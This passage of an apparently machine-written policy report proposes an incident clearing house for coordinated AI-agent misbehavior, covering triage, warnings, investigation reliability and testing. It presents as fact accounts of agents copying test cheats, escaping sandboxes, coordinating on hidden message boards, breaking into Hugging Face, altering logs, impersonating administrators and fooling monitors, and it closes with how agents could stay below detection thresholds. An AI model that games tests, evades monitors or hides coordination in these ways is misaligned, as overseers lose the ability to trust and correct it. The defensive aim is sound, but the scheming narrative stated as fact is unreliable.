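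Contact mattered much more once there was a cheat to copy. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each and let every agent see the work of six neighbors. Agents with at least one cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On one problem, the share of cheaters grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds. On a second problem, no agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

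The figures for teams and networks come from one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. An accepted cheat also increased cheating in the other OpenAI models and in two freely downloadable ones, but Claude Opus 5.5 never copied it and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem. The study is strong evidence that cheating can spread this way, but it doesn't measure how often that happens in ordinary use.

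Each of these agents cheated to pass its own test and would have gained nothing from the others' success, so they were not coordinating in the sense of serving a common end. Yet two of the four checks would point toward coordination, because an investigator would see that the behavior followed contact between agents and that, in many cases, one agent had got its method from another. The evidence against coordination is that the agents all did the same thing, each for itself. Comparing their text might not have connected them at all, because in the experiment where Vaid reports on this, every agent that cheated wrote original code.

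A cheat spread in a similar way among 100 Google DeepMind agents working on mathematical proofs. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that one agent found it could redefine a theorem's symbols so that the automatic checker accepted a trivial proof. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the fraudulent ones while looking for good techniques. The cheat could therefore spread through a library meant for honest work, without any agent setting up a secret channel.

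Imitation can also become part of a joint plan. In reasoning quoted by Anderson, one agent in the Hugging Face attack decided to continue partly because of "peers doing it". The agents in that attack also shared tools and divided the work. A clearing house that finds imitation should therefore keep the case open and watch for agents that begin to depend on each other.

### Where the checks leave coordination undecided

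Anderson distinguishes between misbehavior that spreads from one agent to another and misbehavior that many agents pick up from a shared environment, such as a popular website or a company's code. The two are hard to separate when an agent wrote the text that the others found in that environment. The gibberish on the hobby forum in the invented week fits both explanations. Records of who posted it and who read it might settle the question, but the moderator may not have kept them.

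Tests on copies of a model can also be inconclusive. If a new copy run in isolation picks the same file-sharing site as the suspected agents, those agents could have chosen it without contact, but they might still have been in contact. Similarly, if agents at eight companies use the same payment card, a single operator may be running them, or they may all have found the same stolen card. The card issuer or the model provider might know which is true, but the eight companies would not.

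Agents' written reasoning can help, but it isn't always reliable. Anthropic found that one type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the targets were simulated. An agent's statement that it was working alone should therefore carry less weight than a log of what it read and when.

When the evidence doesn't settle the cause, the clearing house should record a rough probability for each explanation, such as "shared fault 60%, imitation 25%, communication 15%." This is more useful than having to pick one, especially if the record also includes which log would change the probabilities most.

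### Does the first response depend on the answer?

A shared fault can need as urgent a warning as a coordinated attack. Anthropic had identified its first three incidents by July 24. The two victims it reached had not noticed the break-ins, and other developers were using the same supplier. Advice to check whether test machines could reach the internet would have been right that day, whether or not the models were coordinating. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Irregular has since cut off internet access for all the models it tests. This works against both misconfiguration and agents that communicate over the internet.

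Vaid's results also suggest that waiting can make a warning much less effective, because the behavior may look normal by then. After an honest teammate warned against a cheat, 20% of agents cheated when the record carried no label on it, compared with 82% when the record showed it as accepted. These warnings went to agents, not companies, so the figures don't carry over directly.

The argument for settling the cause first is that a wrong diagnosis can lead to the wrong response. Each company can repair a shared fault on its own, and the supplier can announce it openly. But agents that communicate might read a public warning, or move to another channel when one site shuts them out. After OpenAI rebuilt its package store in July, for example, its agents soon had a new message board. A hasty rebuild can also destroy the messages that would have shown whether agents were coordinating. Mistaking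 a bad update for coordination, on the other hand, does the usual harm of a false alarm.

These reasons justify care over a warning's content and recipients, but they are weak grounds for delaying it. In an early warning, the clearing house can describe the behavior without naming a cause, ask recipients to save their logs before changing anything, and recommend steps that help under either explanation. While communication between agents remains plausible, the warning should go only to people who can keep it from their agents. The diagnosis matters more when the proposed step is disruptive, such as switching off a hospital's scheduling agents. Before recommending such a step, the clearing house should at least compare sites with and without the suspected shared cause, which could take only a few hours if members have already reported their model versions and suppliers.

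## Investigating an alert and warning others

After an alert, someone has to decide whether to phone a hospital at night, what to ask its staff and whom else to tell. A clearing house owns none of the systems involved and usually can't give orders, so it depends on organizations answering its questions and believing its warnings. The CERT Coordination Center has worked under similar conditions since 1988.

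### The CERT Coordination Center as a model

The Morris worm infected an estimated 6,000 computers in November 1988, about a tenth of the internet. Researchers at several universities soon worked out how to stop it but had trouble telling others. Many sites had cut their network connections to protect themselves, so they received no email. A friend of the worm's author posted instructions within hours, but hardly anybody saw them for about a day. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, responded by funding the center at Carnegie Mellon, which ran a telephone hotline.

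An AI clearing house also needs a way to reach members that doesn't depend on the affected network, and a way to check who is calling, because agents can pose as people. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) quotes a finding that agents on the German wiki posed as its administrator under an almost identical name. Staff should confirm any surprising report, or any request to drop a case, by calling a number they already have.

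Much of the center's work concerns software flaws. A researcher who finds one may fear a lawsuit from the vendor, while the vendor may fear that the researcher will publish before a fix exists. The center passes the report to the vendor and can withhold the researcher's name. In its early years it said little publicly until vendors had fixes, and critics complained that reports disappeared. Some of them published flaws themselves on Bugtraq, a public mailing list. In 2000 the center adopted a default deadline of 45 days, after which it publishes whether or not the vendor has a fix. This gives the vendor time to work and assures the researcher that the flaw will be made public, so the two don't have to trust each other as long as they both trust the center.

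Agents can do a lot of damage in 45 days, so a clearing house for AI needs shorter deadlines for warnings. It might give a developer a few hours to comment before it warns other members, and 45 days before it publishes an account of the case. It should warn a likely victim immediately.

### Six steps after an alert

The times below run from the alert unless the table gives another starting point. They are proposals based on the 2026 cases, not established standards. A case is urgent if agents may be breaking into systems, using stolen credentials, copying themselves or disabling monitoring.

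| Step | Urgent case | Other cases | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 30 minutes | 1 working day | Duty analyst |
| Request to preserve evidence | 1 hour | 1 working day | Duty analyst |
| Questions to members | Sent within 2 hours, answered within 6 | Answered within 3 working days | Case lead |
| Provisional judgment | 8 hours | 5 working days | Case lead, after a second analyst challenges it |
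| Warning | Immediately to a likely victim; to others within 1 hour of the judgment | Within 1 working day of the judgment | Duty director |
| Closure with reasons | 30 days, or a dated decision to keep the case open | The same | A reviewer who did not work on the case |

**Triage** determines how fast to work. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes three criteria: how much damage the system could do, whether a compromise is confirmed or only possible, and whether there are signs of a link between companies. OpenAI now gives its own responders thirty minutes to show that a severe alert is false. A duty analyst should be able to start a case alone, because waiting for a manager would use up most of that time.

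The clearing house should ask members to **preserve evidence** before it asks them detailed questions, because the first response often destroys evidence. When OpenAI rebuilt its package store, for example, it erased the agents' message board. Members should copy logs and messages to a place their agents can't reach, and note who made the copy and when. If a machine is dangerous, staff can usually disconnect it without wiping or restarting it.

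The case lead should ask members for facts, such as when an address first appeared in a log, without revealing other members' answers. For comparison, the lead should also ask the same questions of some members that reported nothing.

**The provisional judgment** is a rough probability for each explanation, and the second analyst should argue for the strongest innocent one. Eight hours would have been fast enough for Hugging Face if an alert had come on July 9 or early on July 10, since the agents got in on July 11. It would have been too slow for OpenAI on July 19, when agents read its stored secrets in less than eight hours, so a likely victim should get a call before anyone reaches a judgment.

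A more senior person should decide whether to warn members, because a warning can lead them to shut down useful systems. Someone new to the case should decide when to close it, because the case lead may be reluctant to admit a mistake or abandon a theory. The record should state the conclusion, the reasons and what would reopen the case, and everyone who sent a report should hear the result. "Unresolved" is an acceptable conclusion. If the Justice Department's inquiry into its SolarWinds server had ended with such a record in a shared file, Volexity's investigators might have found it that July.

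In the invented week from the opening, software might match the server address in the hospital's report with the one in the accounting firm's. Within an hour, both organizations have saved their logs and disconnected the server. The case lead questions them and ten members that had reported nothing, and phones the forum moderator, who isn't a member. Three of the ten find the same address. That evening, the estimated probabilities are 55% for a shared fault, 35% for communication between agents and 10% for something else, so members receive a warning to block the address and save their logs, with no cause named. Two weeks later, a developer finds the test setup that had sent out the address, and the reviewer closes the case as a shared fault.

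OpenAI's three alerts in June and July all fell on weekends, so someone must always be on duty. Staffing one post for all 168 hours of the week takes about five full-time people. A new clearing house that can't afford this could share a night desk with an existing computer emergency response team.

### Who may pass a warning on

Members will share more information if they know how widely it will be passed on. Security teams indicate this with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that began with a British government agency in the early 2000s. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, now maintains the protocol.

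| Label | Who may see the information | Possible use in an AI case |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals who receive it | The name of a company whose agents may be responsible |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organization who need it | Account names under investigation |
| AMBER | Those people, and clients who need it | Addresses that a supplier's customers should block |
| GREEN | The wider security community, but not the public | A description of how the agents behave |
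| CLEAR | Anyone | General safety advice |

Traffic Light Protocol labels are a convention, and anyone who breaks them usually loses only the trust of others. An employee who pastes an AMBER warning into an AI assistant may be showing it to a copy of the model under investigation. Warnings should therefore also state which AI systems, if any, may process them.

### Where information sharing has disappointed

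Many US industries have information-sharing centers, which collect threat reports from members and send them to the rest, often without naming the source. A presidential directive encouraged these centers in 1998, and the financial industry opened one the next year. The centers know their industry's systems and already have their members' trust, so an AI clearing house could warn hospitals through the health industry's center instead of recruiting every hospital.

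However, companies have little incentive to contribute, because they do the work and take the legal risk while the benefit goes mostly to others. The US government's automated system for exchanging threat indicators opened in 2016. In mid-2018, the news site Nextgov reported that only six organizations outside the federal government were contributing to it, although well over a hundred were receiving its data. In 2024, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that the number of indicators shared had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, partly because a major contributor had stopped sending them.

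These figures show how fragile a pool is when a few members supply most of its indicators, though counting indicators is a crude test because one good indicator can be more useful than many stale ones. A clearing house for AI would be similarly fragile because it would depend on a handful of developers.

Restricting warnings to members that contribute would punish free riders, but it would also cut off hospitals and small websites that rarely have anything to report. A better condition of membership is to answer questions on time, including when the answer is "we looked and found nothing". The clearing house could publish each large member's response rate.

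### Proposals and bodies for AI

In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) adapted the software-flaw model to AI. *Finders*, such as developers and independent researchers, would report a dangerous capability to a government *coordinator*, which would pass important reports to *defenders*, the agencies and companies able to respond. Defenders would be told before the public so that they had as much time as possible to act. O'Brien and colleagues ask Congress to name the coordinator and suggest that Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which houses the CERT center, could help write common terms for reports.

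This plan covers what a model can do, such as helping to design a pathogen, not what agents have done. A report that a model can hack servers would not reveal that its agents were meeting on a wiki. O'Brien and colleagues also warn that vague definitions could lead companies to report too much, for fear of liability, or too little, for fear of losing legal protection.

Mehta's system, proposed in July 2026, is closer to what pooling requires. It covers AI that developers use internally, which is where the Hugging Face attack began, and accepts reports of security compromises and signs of lost control as well as capabilities. Its first layer keeps the finders, coordinator and defenders but adds working groups with agreed plans for steps such as isolating a network or revoking access. These groups would be independent of the companies whose reports they handle.

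The second layer borrows from Basel III, the international banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis, and would require stronger safeguards for riskier systems. One of its measures estimates how much damage a model could do:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the computing power used in training, A is the model's autonomy and R is its reach into other systems, with A and R each between 0 and 1. A model in a perfect sandbox would score near zero, so Mehta sets a minimum R for highly capable models and recalculates the score when their reach changes. But in the July attack, OpenAI believed its test agents were isolated, so it would have reported a low R just as they were reaching the internet. A clearing house should not let a low score reduce the priority of an alert that suggests the sandbox has failed.

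Both plans are still proposals. Mehta describes a voluntary pilot and acknowledges that neither of the US agencies suggested for it has the authority to require incident reports or enforce a response.

In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, announced that its member companies had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Its members then included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The forum is well placed to connect developers, but the German wiki's moderator wasn't part of it. The exchanges are also private, so outsiders can't tell how often a warning has led anyone to act.

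A June 2026 executive order (Federal Register, 2026) gave the US Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" to find software vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs. The White House announced it in July as a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services share information, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). It deals with software flaws that AI discovers, not with misbehavior by AI agents, but it has already brought together many of the organizations that a clearinghouse for agents would need.

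Other federal work is scattered:

- The White House's Super Intelligence Force told developers in October to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. In November it discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, as EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) describes.
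- CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, set up a framework called ANCHOR-CI in the summer to expand information sharing about critical infrastructure (Edwards (2026), in *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*, describes it). But CISA has been missing from the task force's public plans. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that this could hamper work with infrastructure operators.
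- The Commerce Department's AI center, now called CAISSI, is supposed to be independent. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the White House recently asked its officials to report informally to one of its offices. A company may hesitate to send confidential reports to a center if it doesn't know who else will read them.

None of these bodies has publicly taken on the whole job of comparing reports of agent misbehavior from different organizations and warning the others.

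### Who can order a pause

Those who run agents have the clearest power to stop them. A developer can halt its own tests and cut off customers' access to its models. A deployer can switch off its own agents, and a cloud company can suspend an account if its contract allows. A clearing house can only advise them to take these steps.

| Body | Power over a developer |
|---|---|
| Clearing house, or the coordinator in either proposal | Can advise a pause |
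| Frontier Model Forum | Can pass on information; each member decides |
| US AI cybersecurity clearinghouse | Voluntary cooperation |
| Super Intelligence Force | Can apply political pressure; its accord with developers is nonbinding |
| European Commission | Can formally request that a provider reduce a serious risk or restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine one that refuses |
| Courts | Can order a party to stop, under existing law |

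The Commission's power is the strongest in the table, but it concerns models on the market and may not cover internal tests of unreleased ones. In the United States, according to A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, the June order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing or approval before release. That limits what officials can do under the order but doesn't stop a court from acting under another law, although a court would rarely act within eight hours.

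Members could narrow the gap by agreeing in advance to pause a specific run for up to 24 hours at the duty director's written request, unless a named executive refuses in writing. The company would keep control, but it could no longer turn down a request by ignoring it. This suits a test, where a day's delay does little harm. A hospital would need an agreement that lets it keep essential agents running under close supervision.

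### How reliable is the evidence?

A clearing house will often have to rely on records that the company under investigation holds. The inquiry by Wijk and colleagues into the Hugging Face attack shows what outsiders can learn this way. They first spent two days at OpenAI with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they questioned the selection, OpenAI invited them back twice. On the last visit they received 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which they already had. In total they spent six days on site, examined about 1,300 transcripts and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

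They had taken "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, for a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit, with a wider sample, they learned that it was an agent's name and usually referred to one of the main organizers. A clearing house should ask for a broad sample at the start, because a firm judgment issued after the first visit would have missed this.

To check their coverage, the investigators took 100 random messages and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the main board. The check was sensible, but the sample was small. Even if they had traced all 100 messages, as many as 3% of the roughly 63,000 text messages, or about 1,900, could have been untraceable.

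Many transcripts were millions of tokens (word fragments) long, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that had run about 5% of the agents in the attack. The analysis agents wrote more than a thousand pages and made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One described a deceptive act without making clear that it was malicious, and a second suggested that even this description might be too harsh because other agents had approved the act.

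Wijk and colleagues found no case in which the analysis agents had lied, but they were not confident that they would have noticed a lie. *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports their warning that this reliance on AI could weaken the investigation. The work used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI.

The transcripts were not fully reliable, because agents had altered parts of about 7% of them. The investigators found only alterations that were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones, and their search is known to have missed some cases.

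### The criticism and the reply

Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, object that three people had six days for an enormous task and that OpenAI "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". OpenAI also set the dates, and the two sides agreed to limit the inquiry to seven questions. Six were close to ones METR had already proposed, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The investigators could not run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents or examine how its training had led to the behavior. In a LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one reader argued against calling the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and could refuse to invite the investigators next time.

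The investigators acknowledge in the report that they knew harsh findings might discourage companies from inviting outsiders, and that this affected their judgment calls during drafting and redaction. But they add that "we stand by our substantive claims and conclusions". They took no payment beyond the credits, and they published the terms of access. They state that the report notes every important redaction OpenAI made, and they credit OpenAI with sharing more data when they asked. Jackson and Ford report that one of the investigators, Ajeya Cotra, has since said that outside investigation shouldn't depend on companies volunteering for it.

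The criticism is strongest on the questions the agreement left out, since readers can't learn from this report whether the July behavior was part of a wider pattern. It is weaker on the central finding that agents coordinated and attacked Hugging Face, which is based on the agents' own messages and matches Hugging Face's records. Claims about the agents' motives fall in between because they depend more on how AI analysts selected and summarized the transcripts.

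METR had set a higher standard before the investigation began. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR thinks outside researchers need to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so a clearing house would have to issue its warning long before the investigation could finish.

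*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies in the White House accord have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. The accord is nonbinding, according to a description quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Auditors already in place could start work sooner than investigators who must first negotiate access, but a company that hires its own auditor can replace it. For a serious case, the clearing house should choose the investigators and set the questions.

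Investigators will probably still need AI to read the records. They should use a model from a different developer where possible and have people check a random sample of its summaries against the originals. If people check 60 summaries and find no serious errors, investigators can be 95% confident that the rate of serious errors is below about 5%. That check can miss a rare but important deception, so people should also read the original records behind any claim that would lead to a warning.

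### Why separate parties should hold records

OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, a day after agents had gained administrator rights over the systems that ran it. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the board, but could not rule it out. Daily copies made by another organization would have helped settle the question.

Suppose two organizations each hold their own record of the same event, and each record has a 7% chance of having been altered at the point that matters. If the two are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 0.07², or about 0.5%. The benefit disappears if the same agents can alter both records, or if one is an automatic copy of the other. Records from opposite ends of a connection are better, such as a developer's log of what its agent sent and a website's log of what it received.

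Companies can gain some of this protection without giving outsiders their full logs. Each could send the clearing house an hourly hash of its logs. If investigators later received a log that didn't match its hash, they would know someone or something had changed it. A matching hash wouldn't prove the log was accurate when the company made it, so investigators would still need the website's record.

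### Public warning or secrecy?

A private warning reaches only the people on a list. The chemistry teacher whose wiki the agents used would not have been on such a list, and neither would the owners of most small websites. Public disclosure can also bring in evidence. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and volunteers began finding more of the wiki agents' sites within hours of the first public report.

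Secrecy also harms the people affected. Moody writes that OpenAI seems to have known about the wiki before the public did, though the "many months" Moody gives is probably too long, since the agents were active there in late May and the story broke in early September. Even a few weeks' notice could have spared the moderator much work and helped other site owners know what to look for.

The main argument for secrecy is that a warning may tip off the people or agents responsible. A human operator could delete accounts and switch to new ones. Agents could change channels, even if the warning was private, by finding it in the files of an organization they had entered. An early warning may also be wrong, and a public accusation is hard to take back.

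A rough calculation can help decide how long to delay a public warning. Suppose a scheme reaches three new organizations a day and a warning would halve that rate. Each day of delay then adds 1.5 victims. Suppose a warning also has a 20% chance of tipping off the operator, which would let the scheme run ten days longer at the reduced rate and reach 15 more organizations. The risk of tipping off the operator then adds an expected 0.2 × 15, or three, victims. Two days of delay would add the same number, so the delay should last at most two days. These numbers are invented, and real ones would be uncertain, but the duty director should have to write down similar estimates before delaying a warning.

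When to publish a warning also depends on the likely cause. If the cause is a shared fault, a warning won't tip anyone off, so the clearing house can publish as soon as it has useful advice, unless the details would help attackers. If the agents come from one developer, the clearing house should tell that developer first, because the developer may be able to stop them all at once. If a human operator seems to be directing the agents, police may ask for time to trace the accounts. The clearing house should agree only to a fixed delay and keep warning likely victims privately during it.

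Most cases will need two versions of the warning. The private version gives members the account names, addresses and other indicators under an AMBER label, through a channel their AI agents can't read. The public version describes the behavior, explains how to save evidence and gives a contact for people who have seen something similar. If the private version hasn't led to an answer within two days, the duty director should release the public version or record why not.

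## Testing whether the system would catch a real case

A clearing house could run for years without finding any coordinated AI action, and nobody would know whether there had been none or it had missed every case. To find out, someone has to test it on cases where the answer is already known.

### What to measure

| Measure | What can make it misleading |
|---|---|
| Share of true cases detected | Nobody can count the real cases that everyone missed |
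| Time from first trace to alert | It depends on which trace counts as the first |
| False alerts per month | It looks better if staff close doubtful cases as "unresolved" |
| Share of alerts that prove real | It falls when real cases are rare, even if the test is just as good |
| Analyst hours per alert | It leaves out the hours that members spend answering questions |

The share of cases a system detects means little unless we also know how long detection took. In the anthrax simulations by Buckeridge and colleagues, surveillance set to give one false alarm every 40 days eventually detected 82% to 98% of the releases, but usually not before doctors did.

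Whoever runs the test also has to decide in advance which event to measure the delay from. OpenAI dates the first file that agents wrote to its package store to April 20, 2026, the first message on the original board to May 12, and the first message on the board used in the attack to July 8. The match with Hugging Face came on July 20, so the delay was 91, 69 or 12 days, depending on the starting event.

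*Framework for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems for Early Detection of Outbreaks* (Buehler, Hopkins and colleagues) divides the time between exposure and the first public health measure into stages. A clearing house could similarly record when a trace appeared, when a member noticed it, when the report arrived, when software linked it to another, when an analyst began work and when a warning went out. If most of the delay comes before anyone files a report, faster software won't help much.

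Someone also has to decide what counts as a real case. An alert that uncovers a dangerous shared fault is worth investigating even if no agents were coordinating. The clearing house should therefore publish both the share of alerts that revealed coordination and the share that led to any useful action.

### Why most alerts will be false

Suppose software sorts a month's reports into 10,000 possible cases, and 10 of them involve coordinated AI action. A test that is right 99% of the time flags 99% of the real cases and 1% of the others. That produces about 10 real alerts and 100 false ones, so only about 9% of the alerts are real.

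A second check on the flagged groups can change this dramatically, but only if it makes different mistakes.

| Procedure | Real alerts | False alerts | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test, 99% right | 9.9 | 99.9 | 9% |
| Add an independent check, 99% right | 9.8 | 1.0 | 91% |
| Add an independent check, 90% right | 8.9 | 10.0 | 47% |
| Add a 99% check that half of the false alerts always pass | 9.8 | 50.4 | 16% |

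The last row shows what happens if a model update caused half of the false alerts and also makes the second check wrongly confirm them. Two statistical tests on the same reports would often be wrong in the same cases. An outside service's log is a better second check, because a member's reporting habits can't affect it.

At two working days per alert, the first test would require about 11 full-time analysts. With the 99% independent check added, one analyst would be enough, provided the check itself takes little work. But if only one of the 10,000 groups were a real case, the two tests together would still produce as many false alerts as real ones.

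### Adding invented outbreaks to real data

Disease surveillance has the same shortage of real cases. *Equine syndromic surveillance in Colorado using veterinary laboratory testing order data* found only a few outbreaks of common horse diseases in its data and none of rare ones, so it added simulated outbreaks to the historical counts. Testers then know exactly when each outbreak began, an advantage that *Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks* also notes.

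Jackson, Baer and colleagues (2007), in *A simulation study comparing aberration detection algorithms for syndromic surveillance*, ran a large test of this kind with emergency department records from the Seattle area. They created 310 artificial outbreaks that varied in three ways:

- **Size**, from 5 to 50 extra patients
- **Duration**, from 1 to 32 days
- **Shape**, following five historical patterns, such as a sudden airborne release or slow spread between people

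They added each outbreak to the real daily counts of four kinds of illness, varying its start date across every other day of 2004. They ran six detection methods on the resulting 226,920 datasets.

To compare the methods fairly, the researchers set each one to raise an alert once every 100 days on the unaltered data. They did not call these alerts false alarms, because the data were bound to include real outbreaks such as winter flu. A clearing house should likewise not assume that alerts on its old reports are false, since those reports may include coordination that nobody recognized.

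The best method, which allowed for weekdays, months, holidays and long-term trends, detected 54% of the outbreaks, compared with 34% for a simple seven-day baseline. The best method found 85% of outbreaks when there were usually two patients a day, but only 28% when there were usually 60. It detected a one-day doubling from 35 patients to 70 in 84% of trials, and a one-day rise of 20 patients in 46%.

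Jackson and colleagues point out that these methods caught large, sudden rises, which a doctor, or anyone looking at a chart, would probably notice anyway. The methods were least reliable for small or slow rises, where people most need help.

The results also depend heavily on the outbreaks that testers invent. The best method in the later New York test by Mathes and colleagues found only 19%, even though it was allowed five times as many alerts. *Simulated Anthrax Attacks and Syndromic Surveillance* tested a system with an imagined release of anthrax at the Mall of America in Minnesota. Kaufmann, Pesik and Meltzer (*Syndromic Surveillance in Bioterrorist Attacks*, 2005) calculated that infecting 15% of the people there would produce about 19,000 cases. Detecting an attack that large would be little evidence that the system could detect a small one.

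### Planting reports at several members

A clearing house can adapt this method by adding synthetic reports to a copy of last year's real ones. It might vary three things:

- **Number:** 2, 5 or 12 members have a report.
- **Strength:** the reports share a private server name, a tool and a behavior, or only a behavior.
- **Delay:** the reports arrive within an hour, three days or three weeks of each other.

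That makes 27 combinations. Running each one 20 times gives 540 trials, which software can run without disturbing anyone. For each trial, the clearing house records whether and when it linked the reports, and how many unrelated reports it put in the same case.

Twenty trials give only a rough estimate of the system's success rate. If the system links the reports in 15 of them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 91%. With 75 successes in 100 trials, the range narrows to 65–83%.

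These trials start with a report, so they can't test whether anyone would have filed it. A smaller number of tests should start by planting harmless traces, such as an invented account name, in members' own logs. The testers can see whether staff notice the trace, report it and copy the name correctly. OpenAI is adding automated probes inside the company to check regularly that its controls work, but a pool also needs tests that span organizations.

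Some of the planted cases should have an innocent shared cause, such as an invented model update. If the right answer were always coordination, an analyst who always reported coordination would get a perfect score. Someone outside the duty team should keep a sealed list of the planted cases and check it before any warning goes out. Staff should remove these cases from the data afterward so that the background rates aren't distorted.

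### Unannounced exercises

Even if the software links the reports correctly, the system can fail if nobody responds. An exercise might begin at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, with matching reports from a hospital and a cloud company. The testers would time how long the duty analyst takes to open the case, count how many members save their logs, and check whether the right person receives the warning. They could also have someone pose as a member and ask the analyst to drop the case.

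Past tests of the US Defense Department suggest that such exercises can expose large gaps. In 1996, the General Accounting Office, the auditing arm of Congress, described about 38,000 test attacks that a defense agency had made on the department's computers since 1992. About 65% succeeded. The targeted organizations detected 988 of the successful attacks, or roughly 4%, and reported only 267 of those. Monitoring has improved enormously since then, but the failure to report nearly three-quarters of the detected attacks is still instructive.

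Cyber Storm, a 2006 exercise run by the Department of Homeland Security, involved more than 100 public and private organizations. According to the official report, participants generally handled single attacks well but treated most incidents as separate events and struggled to work out what was happening across industries. They knew it was an exercise, so they might have done worse in an unannounced one.

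An unannounced exercise needs limits when hospitals are involved. One senior person at each organization should know about it and be able to stop it, and nobody should switch off a working system as part of it.

### Replaying July 2026

A different kind of test is to work out when various reporting rules would have produced an alert about the attack on Hugging Face. The answers below are a reconstruction that assumes both companies belonged to the pool, followed the rule and reported within 24 hours of noticing something.

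**The harm rule** requires a report only after confirmed harm to another organization. An alert follows when two such reports share an indicator.

The behavior rule requires a report when agents both communicate through a channel nobody set up and exceed their network limits. One report is enough to trigger an alert.

The matching rule raises an alert when a report of a break-in shares a private host name with any report from the previous 14 days, including reports of less serious behavior.

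To estimate the number of innocent alerts, suppose the pool receives 6,000 short reports a week, as in the earlier example, and 1% of them meet the behavior rule. Suppose also that it receives 20 reports of harmful break-ins a week, and that any two unrelated reports have a 1 in 100,000 chance of sharing a private host name.

| Rule | Earliest alert | Reports needed | Innocent alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
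| Harm | July 20 | Hugging Face's and OpenAI's | Less than one a year |
| Behavior | May 27 | One from the OpenAI team that saw the activity in May | About 60 a week |
| Matching | July 14 | OpenAI's on its compromised package store, and Hugging Face's on the break-in | About 2 a week |

The harm rule would not have saved any time, because OpenAI did not know until July 20 that its agents had harmed anyone else. The behavior rule would have triggered by far the earliest. Even if the May team had not reported, the responders to the June 27 alert could still have triggered it by June 28.

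But an early alert is easy to overlook. By July 8, when the agents regained internet access, the May report would have been mixed in with about 360 innocent ones. OpenAI's responders knew about the message board in June and let the test continue, so an outside analyst might also have set the report aside.

The July 14 date for the matching rule is optimistic. The alert would have come that day only if OpenAI had included the server's name in a report by July 6, the rebuilt server had kept that name, and Hugging Face had found it within a day of shutting the agents out. If Hugging Face found the name only while preparing its disclosure, the alert would have come around July 16. The public disclosure alone would not have been enough, because Hugging Face named no host or account in it that another organization could have matched.

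On either date, the alert would have come in time to help OpenAI but too late to help Hugging Face. A rule based on the traces left at other services on July 9 and 10 would not have protected Hugging Face either, because there is no public evidence that anyone at those services noticed the traces at the time.

A replay also makes a rule look better than it is if its designer wrote the rule after seeing the answer. The matching rule looks good partly because a host name happened to solve this case. A fairer test would be to write down the rules now and apply them unchanged to the next confirmed case.

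### Cases nobody thought to invent

Synthetic cases reflect what their designers can imagine. For example, after OpenAI rebuilt its package store, agents put their messages in folder names instead of files. A tester who had planted only suspicious files would have missed that possibility.

Several teams should therefore write the cases without seeing each other's work, and at least one team should not know how the detection software works. Real cases with altered names, dates and services can supplement the invented ones. The clearing house should also keep some real cases from the people who adjust the software, so it can test the system on events the system was not built to find.

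The clearing house's public claims should be equally limited. Buehler and colleagues write that a system can credibly reassure people only if it has shown that it can detect outbreaks of the kind and size it is ruling out. A clearing house that has reliably linked planted cases spread across 12 members can't say much about a scheme involving two.

### Staying below the threshold

Agents that know a detection rule may adapt to it. If an alert requires three reports about one service, they could spread their activity over many services and leave one or two traces at each. They could learn the rule without stealing it, by watching which actions bring a response.

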